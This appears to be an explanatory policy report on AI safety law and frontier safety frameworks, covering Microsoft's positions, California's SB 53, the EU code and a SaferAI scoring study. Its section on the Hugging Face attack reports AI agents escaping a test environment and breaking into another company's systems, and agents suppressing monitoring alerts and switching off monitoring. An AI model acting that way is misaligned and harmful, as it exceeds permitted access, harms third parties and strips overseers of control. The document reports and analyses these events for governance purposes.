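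From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. It also handled more than 450 sensitive-use reviews, compared with almost 150 in an eleven-month period before the 2023 blueprint. More than 30 percent of the recent sensitive-use cases involved agents or similar autonomy. Microsoft appears to use the review process widely, but these numbers are weak evidence that the process constrains the company, because they don't show how many releases it delayed, changed or cancelled.

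Outside testers could provide better evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI signed agreements on 5 May with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI can evaluate their models before and after release, and the developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers a second agreement, with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued that testing helps to establish whether systems work as intended and to stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks.

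In 2023 Microsoft reported on its own use of a NIST document, whereas now NIST's staff can examine the model. The access is voluntary, though, and Microsoft's executives still decide whether to release the model. Politics can also interrupt such access. ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* reports that President Trump called on developers to stop sharing unreleased systems with AISI, and that Anthropic then kept its newest model from the institute. Trump has reportedly since reversed the ban.

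### Microsoft's requests in 2026

In The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026), Smith criticizes the US government's approach to AI as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and argues that businesses cannot plan without rules.

He was more specific in an interview with the BBC in October. Geo News' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the law to require companies to write incident reports, and global rules to ensure that victims learn of breaches by rogue AI agents. He also asked for an "emergency brake", similar to the safety brakes of 2023. ITPro reports that he wanted independent government bodies to evaluate new AI technology, and thought the UK was best placed to lead because of AISI's expertise.

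Smith compared AI with milk and washing machines, which already have safety rules, and said, "We should build on that knowledge." This idea is more demanding than the 2023 procurement rule because food inspectors are independent of the dairies they inspect, while suppliers under that rule would have vouched for themselves.

In a blog post quoted in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for industry standards where existing ones are insufficient. He called for an engineering approach that surrounds unpredictable models with predictable controls and human oversight.

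The clearest statement on how state and federal law should relate comes from a trade group, the Business Software Alliance (BSA). Its members include Microsoft and OpenAI, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* (2026). In January, BSA (2026) urged Congress to set national rules for the safety of frontier models and to override state laws on the same topic, such as California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. BSA argued that these laws address national security problems, such as weapons of mass destruction, which the federal government is often better placed to handle. BSA speaks for its members collectively, so its position does not establish what Microsoft thinks of either law.

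Congress may not give BSA what it wants. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would originally have barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors released a plan in November that would let more protective state laws stand. Under that plan, developers would face a national minimum and stricter rules in some states.

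### What Microsoft would gain and lose

Microsoft's main promises and requests involve quite different acts:

| Promise or request | Year | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Implement NIST's framework within Microsoft | 2023 | Adopt |
| State alignment with NIST's framework in customer contracts | 2023 | Attest |
| Buy critical federal systems only from suppliers that attest | 2023 | Buy |
| Write NIST profiles for public-sector uses | 2023 | Extend |
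| Develop standards for highly capable models | 2023 | Extend |
| Require safety brakes in critical infrastructure | 2023 | Legislate |
| License powerful models and their data centres | 2023 | Legislate |
| Require incident reports and notice to victims | 2026 | Legislate |
| Have independent government bodies evaluate new AI | 2026 | Legislate |

Microsoft needs to do little extra work to adopt NIST's framework and attest to it. In 2023 it already had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI and a standard that resembled the framework. A supplier with ten employees would have to build much of this before it could honestly sign the same attestation. The procurement rule might therefore have helped Microsoft win federal contracts, even if the rule was good policy. Microsoft did propose starting with only critical decision systems and offering guidance to smaller organisations, which would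 have reduced their disadvantage.

A common framework would also let Microsoft use one set of records for many customers and governments. A binding rule would apply to competitors that might otherwise save money by skipping tests. Licensing could benefit Microsoft's cloud business, because developers of powerful models would need licensed data centres and Microsoft owns many of the kind that would qualify. Microsoft wrote that developers and infrastructure operators could get licences for their own facilities, but few could afford to build such facilities.

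A law that makes frameworks binding also creates legal risk for a company that has already written a detailed one, because the company can be penalised for breaking each specific promise. A promise to reassess a model every six months is easier to enforce than a promise to reassess it after "material changes", which leaves room for argument. Companies therefore have a reason to write more vaguely once a law applies. Microsoft's revision fits this pattern, although the company gives a different reason for it.

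Such interests make some people suspicious when technology companies ask for regulation. Geo News describes a debate over whether executives who want AI development to slow down are really trying to protect their companies' lead or head off a broader government backlash. That debate is about calls for a slowdown, but the same motives could lead companies to request framework-based rules.

Another criticism is that companies set the standard themselves. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on self-regulation and independent auditors. ITPro does not list Microsoft among the signatories. One critic objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*. The objection applies equally to the Frontier Governance Framework, in which Microsoft defines the risk levels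 and rates its own models. Leong adds that self-regulation offers little recourse against developers who skip safety checks entirely. Microsoft made a similar argument for licensing in 2023.

The suspicion about motives is fair, but a rule can benefit Microsoft and still protect the public. Whether someone outside the company could stop a release matters more. Under the attestation rule nobody could, since a supplier would at worst lose federal sales. A licensing authority could refuse a licence, so Microsoft's executives would lose the final say that their own framework gives them. Smith's proposal for independent evaluators would have the same effect only if a bad result could block a release.

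## How laws turn a developer's own framework into a duty

California chose a lighter method than licensing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but leaves most of the content to them. The governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Since then, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework has risked a civil penalty, even if nobody is harmed.

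### Whom the California law covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later refinement as well as the original training. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

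SB 53 requires only "large" frontier developers to write a framework. A developer is large if its revenue, together with that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model as powerful as OpenAI's without writing a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on penalties mentions only large developers, so the start-up would apparently face no penalty under SB 53 for ignoring these duties.

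The legislature knew that smaller companies might become dangerous later. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

The framework must cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time.

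SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk because a rival's model gives the same answers. Microsoft's framework lets its assessors compare a model with freely downloadable ones, so in principle Microsoft could give a model a low rating for a risk that still counts as catastrophic under SB 53.

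### What a company must write and what it may choose

The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. Several match elements METR found in existing frameworks: capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, internal governance and updates. The company must also describe how it uses outside assessors, draws on recognised standards, responds to critical safety incidents, and reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The last topic is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

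The word "approaches" gives the company a lot of discretion. SB 53 does not set a capability threshold, name a test or require a particular safeguard. A company could arguably describe its approach by writing that it normally relies on its own staff instead of outside assessors. It also does not have to say when it would halt development or withhold a model, although most of the frameworks METR compared include such conditions. A pause commitment becomes a legal duty in California only if the company chooses to put one in its framework.

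When a large developer publishes its risk assessments for a new model, for instance in a system card, it must also state how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

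Under SB 53, a company can change its framework whenever it likes, without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A large developer can incur one by failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The amount depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to write a framework. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a company that skips the same test on five models has committed one violation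 or five.

The attorney general also has to find out that the company skipped the test. SB 53 requires no outside audit, so an employee is the most likely source. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, and the company may not stop them or punish them for it. A large developer must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company and send monthly updates on its investigation. An engineer on another team who noticed the skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

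### Three developers and one missing test

Suppose three large developers, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, each release a new model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Cedar's framework contains the sentence "we will test every new model for biological risk before release". Cedar released a new model without this test, so it is in breach for failing to comply with its own framework. The attorney general does not have to show that the model is dangerous. If Cedar also stated in its system card that it had followed the framework, it probably committed a second violation by making a false statement. It could defend the statement only by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, for example because a manager had received a forged test report.

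The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in this way when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denies the accusation.

Dogwood's framework contains the sentence "we may test new models for biological risk". Dogwood has not broken a promise, because "may" hardly commits it to testing. The attorney general could still argue that the document is inadequate, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" and a list of things a company might do hardly fits that definition. That argument would be strong if the whole framework were this loose, but much weaker if Dogwood had described its thresholds and safeguards properly and hedged only this test.

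Elm's framework started with Cedar's sentence, and Elm replaced it with Dogwood's shortly before release. If Elm published the new version and a justification before the release, it is probably not in breach, even if its only justification was that the test would have delayed the product. A false justification would be riskier, since it could count as a misleading statement about how Elm manages catastrophic risk.

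The timing could make Elm's case harder. Suppose Elm changed the framework on 1 March, released the model on 10 March and published the change on 25 March. Elm met the 30-day deadline, but on the day of release the public could read only the old framework. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published. Elm would reply that the legislature gave it 30 days to publish changes. SB 53 does not settle the question, but I think the attorney general has the better argument, because otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by claiming that it had privately amended the framework the day before.

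All three companies released the same untested model, but only the one that made the firmest promise is clearly in breach, and company lawyers are likely to notice this. The law still makes Dogwood's position more uncomfortable, because its system card must summarise the risk assessments it carried out, and readers can see that one is missing. The legislature wrote that it aimed to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. SB 53 serves the first aim fairly well, but it gives a careless company few legal reasons to take more care if the company's promises were also loose.

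### Anthropic's two documents

A company can also put a strong promise in a document that it believes the legal duty does not cover. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment.

The Midas Project has criticised this arrangement. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise made only in its voluntary policy without risking a penalty for failing to follow its framework. People who know Anthropic mainly for the Responsible Scaling Policy might not realise that the state enforces a different document.

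Anthropic says its compliance framework shows how it meets the law, while its voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond legal requirements or differs from them. This explanation has some merit, since Microsoft, which kept a single framework, loosened some of its promises once laws applied to it.

The separation may also protect Anthropic less than it appears to. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title, and the Responsible Scaling Policy contains protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that the policy is a framework too. Anthropic could answer that the law requires "a" framework and that it has published one. I expect Anthropic would win that argument, but no court seems to have considered it.

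The ban on misleading statements is a better route for the state, because it covers anything a developer says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed to be carrying out a test under its voluntary policy and was not, the state could seek a penalty. The ban would be less useful if Anthropic sincerely made a promise and later broke it, since the promise may not have been false at the time.

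The choice of document makes little difference when a company amends a commitment. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment in 2026, and it could have done the same to an SB 53 framework as long as it published a justification. Keeping the documents separate matters most when a company leaves a promise in place but breaks it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have joined California in passing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The EU has a similar arrangement in the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. These arrangements differ mainly in how much a government or auditor can find out without relying on the company.

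| Law or code | Timing | Notable requirements | Who can check the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | The attorney general, by investigating or suing |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Register with the state; report incidents within 72 hours | A state office that reviews developers |
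| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Undergo independent audits | An independent auditor |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Follow a framework with limits on acceptable risk; send it to the Commission | The European Commission |

New York's registration rule will require developers to identify themselves, whereas California has no list of the companies that SB 53 covers, so its officials have to work out which developers have passed the thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents also matters, because an attack by an AI agent can be over within days. A company that waits the full 15 days allowed in California may report an attack too late for other potential victims to protect themselves. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, however, California gives the developer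 only 24 hours to alert the authorities.

Illinois's audit requirement makes violations easier to detect, because an auditor could discover that Cedar skipped its test without waiting for an employee to come forward. But an auditor who checked only whether Dogwood had followed its framework would find nothing wrong. To catch Dogwood, the auditor would also need authority to judge whether the framework was good enough. California does not yet require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two laws from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may audit AI companies but do not require a developer to hire an auditor.

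The EU asks for more in the framework itself. Its code applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule. A signatory still chooses the level, as under NIST's framework, but must give its own framework and risk assessment to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them.

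The EU code requires signatories to assess certain risks, including chemical and biological ones, whatever their frameworks promise. Dogwood would therefore be in a worse position under the code, and Elm could not avoid the assessment by editing a sentence in its framework.

However, the public may see less of a framework under the code than in California. A signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. This helps explain how Mistral AI could sign the code in 2025 and still be on METR's list of companies without a published framework that December.

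Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties also apply to developers that do not sign, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies. Signatories can point to the code as evidence of compliance, but they do not get the formal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

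The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The power to order a withdrawal is probably more important than the fine, because it gives someone outside the company a say over whether the model stays on the market.

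### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident at a frontier developer happened about six months after SB 53 took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models when hundreds of agents running on them escaped the test environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The state reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later paused some of its training.

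California concluded that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. This is surprising until one reads the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
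- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face seems to have caused no death or injury. As a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, it was the kind of event that can count as a catastrophic risk, but the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion. The remaining category is deception. An agent can escape from a test environment without deceiving anyone, and the definition also excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to bring out. The state's conclusion is therefore a reasonable reading of the law, though one could argue about the deception category.

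A later discovery may fit that category better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, noted that OpenAI had found in the autumn that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. This did not happen in a test of deception. OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on whether the agents used deception and whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company would be the first to judge both points.

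The legislature wrote that incident reports should alert the government to "ongoing and emerging risks", yet for most kinds of incident it required a report only after someone had died or been hurt. The attack on Hugging Face was the sort of warning that the government should receive through such reports. Officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may overlook a serious one, which is a reason for a high threshold. But a legislature could avoid most of that problem by requiring a report whenever a model breaks into someone else's computer system.

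A company that does not have to report an incident may still have broken its framework. SB 53 requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI had promised a particular kind of monitoring in its framework and then failed to do it, the attorney general could seek a penalty for that failure, regardless of how much damage Hugging Face suffered.

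### California sues under older laws

The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation into the incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

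The state brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint's title page and introduction don't mention SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, and breaching another statute can make a practice unlawful. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties and remedies intact, so OpenAI cannot argue that following it protects the company from these claims.

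The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with its assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The office alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That last allegation is very close to what SB 53 prohibits, but the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on a company's public assurances wherever they appeared. Anthropic's voluntary policy could expose it to a similar claim.

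The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the state must show harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If a court accepted this, even a developer with Dogwood's cautious wording could lose, because the court would be judging the company's conduct, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the company's own framework.

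The older laws also offer different remedies. SB 53 provides for a penalty when a company breaks its framework, whereas the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers OpenAI misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

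The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also complains that it knows too little about these events. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but SB 53 would not have given the state much more information. The law requires summaries of risk assessments and reports of critical incidents, and most of the 80 events probably fell under neither requirement.

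OpenAI disputes the state's account. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own systems broke into places they should not have. These disclosures may help OpenAI argue that the problem is hard to prevent, but they do little to answer the claim that the company misled people about its precautions.

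Some of the evidence in the case comes from incidents that OpenAI chose to make public. That is a problem for the state, since other companies may decide to publish less. A clear duty to report such incidents would reduce the problem, because a company that kept quiet would be breaking the law. SB 53 does not create that duty for incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

Private groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They cite incidents such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits could not have sued for an SB 53 penalty, which only the attorney general can seek.

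When the state sued OpenAI in November, no court had ruled on its claims, and there was no public sign of a penalty case under SB 53 itself. Two days later, the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, neither of which a company could avoid by promising less.

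## What the written frameworks commit developers to

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the strength of the law depends on what the developer has promised. Many promises in current frameworks would be hard to break because they don't make clear what would count as a breach.

### Trigger, action, decider, exceptions

An outsider can check a commitment if it specifies a trigger, an action, a decision-maker and any exceptions. Suppose a company writes: "If a model passes more than half of our pathogen test, we will not release it until the safety committee has approved its filters, unless the only user is a government laboratory." Anyone who knew the test result, the committee's decision and the release date could tell whether the company had kept this promise. The promise might still be a bad one, for example if the test is so hard that a dangerous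 model would fail it.

Few real clauses are this clear. The table below covers two clauses from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and one from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0), as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind clause concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

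| Clause | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: halting development | A model reaches the Critical threshold | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The clause on competitors |
| OpenAI: competitors | OpenAI confirms that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI "could adjust" its own safeguards | Not named in the clause, so presumably the same people | OpenAI must meet three conditions first |
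| Google DeepMind: safety cases | Monitoring after release shows a need | The safety case "may be updated" | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | None needed, since the action is optional |

The halting clause is the firmest of these. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. This trigger is fairly specific, although OpenAI applies it with "holistic judgment" instead of a fixed test score. The halt is less firm than it looks, because it ends when OpenAI has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires sufficient safeguards during development, but OpenAI judges whether they are sufficient. The company's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive can decide without it.

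The halting clause became relevant in 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused one type of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. An outsider cannot tell from these announcements whether the clause required more than these pauses. That depends on when OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and whether it had specified the safeguards by then.

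OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before any model became Critical. This was a forecast, so missing it would not have broken a promise. Constantin reported that in August the company was still rewriting the document. OpenAI has continued to use the Critical threshold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that OpenAI had released a second Critical model, to a small group of vetted customers. The 2025 framework permits such a release if the safeguards are good enough, and lists limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard.

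### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's clause on competitors lets it lower its own safeguards if another developer has a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
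- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Suppose a rival releases a freely downloadable model that has no safeguards and helps novices make a known pathogen. A terrorist could use that model instead of OpenAI's, so OpenAI's filters would prevent less harm but still refuse some legitimate biologists. Stelling and colleagues cite a related argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

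But this clause lets OpenAI lower its standard in response to the least careful company in the industry. OpenAI wrote the third condition to prevent "a race to the bottom", yet it could meet that condition with very weak safeguards if the other company had none. The condition about overall risk could prevent a large reduction in safeguards, but OpenAI would assess that risk itself. Outsiders can easily verify only the public acknowledgement.

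Other developers have used similar provisions. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if its own contribution to the risk was small because a competitor was less careful. It said it would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on deployment. Version 2.0 had no such provision.

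Meta builds the comparison with competitors into its threshold, which applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. If a rival's model can already do the same, Meta's model does not reach the threshold, so Meta has no exception to announce. This makes Meta's clause harder to monitor than OpenAI's, since the public might never learn that a competitor's release had affected the result.

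### The SaferAI study

In a study at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, and 50 percent if it addressed the subject moderately but with important gaps. It would have scored 100 percent if it had met the highest possible standard. A promise that "we will" do something scored higher than a statement that "we may consider" it. One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

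Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24 percent, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon both scored 18, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 percent. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place should be treated with some caution.

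The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Highest company | Best of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and new risks, and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting an acceptable level of risk, and thresholds to match | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
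| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they keep working | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Deciding, advising, auditing and reporting | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column describes a hypothetical company that adopted the best-scoring provision on every criterion. Its overall score would be 54 percent, three times the median. This is probably the study's most useful result, because it shows that at least one company was already willing to publish each piece of a much stronger framework.

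However, some of these promises require little of the companies that made them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading on capability. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent for how often it tests, because it promised to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. That is easier to promise when a company's models are far from any dangerous threshold.

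Microsoft scored 18 percent overall, but its scores varied widely by area. It tied for the lowest score on risk identification, at 7 percent, partly because it did not explain why it had left some risks out. But it came third on risk treatment and scored highest of any company on naming the people who own each risk, involving internal auditors, and describing its governance to the public. It scored only 10 percent on outside auditors.

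None of the twelve companies' frameworks stated acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as jailbreaks succeeding less than 1 percent of the time. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

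### "May consider" and "as appropriate"

As described earlier, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. In SaferAI's scoring, which gives some indication of how firm these conditions are, no company scored above 50 percent on a criterion about halting when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 percent or less. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like a pause.

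xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable". xAI would decide what is unjustifiable, and even then it could leave the system running. Oddly, this clause earned xAI 50 percent, the same score as OpenAI got for its promise to halt. The study calls xAI's wording "heavily hedged", so the equal scores suggest that readers should look at the clauses themselves before they rely on the ranking.

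The frameworks did better on how a company decides whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent. A reader can therefore often learn which reports staff must write and which executives will see them, but not what result would require those executives to block a release.

Companies have reason to write "may", because they do not yet know which safeguards will work on future models, and a rigid promise could force them to spend effort on the wrong one. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a document meant to help a company learn. Such wording works much less well under a law like California's, because the attorney general needs a definite promise to enforce.

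Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It had committed to have outside testers examine its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. The later version says only that xAI "may" give vetted testers unredacted versions of its publications and "may notify" law enforcement. xAI also dropped specific capability thresholds from its draft after releasing Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them.

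Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, one threshold covered AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", so outsiders no longer know what to compare the model with. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with the "appropriate governance function". Its internal practice may have stayed the same or even improved, but without a measurable trigger and named decision-makers, the public has less to check that practice against.

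A company can at least explain such a change, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

### Which versions the scores describe

Stelling and colleagues finished scoring before Anthropic published version 3 of its policy, so Anthropic's 34 percent is for version 2.2, from May 2025. Their scores for xAI and Google DeepMind are for the weaker texts of August and September 2025. For OpenAI, they scored the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, which also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, with risk tiers for both. The Preparedness Framework tracks neither as a separate category.

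The study quotes a promise in Microsoft's 2025 framework to reassess every six months. Microsoft loosened that promise in 2026. The new version would probably lose some credit for this and gain some for covering loss of control and manipulation, so it is hard to guess whether its total score would go up or down.

Even an up-to-date score would not show how good a company's commitments are, because the study measures whether a framework contains a commitment, and a poor one can score well. For example, a promise to strengthen filters once 90 percent of jailbreaks succeeded would be the kind of measurable target that the authors want, but it would provide almost no protection. The scores are also based only on what companies wrote, so a careful company that publishes little may score below a careless one with a well-written framework.

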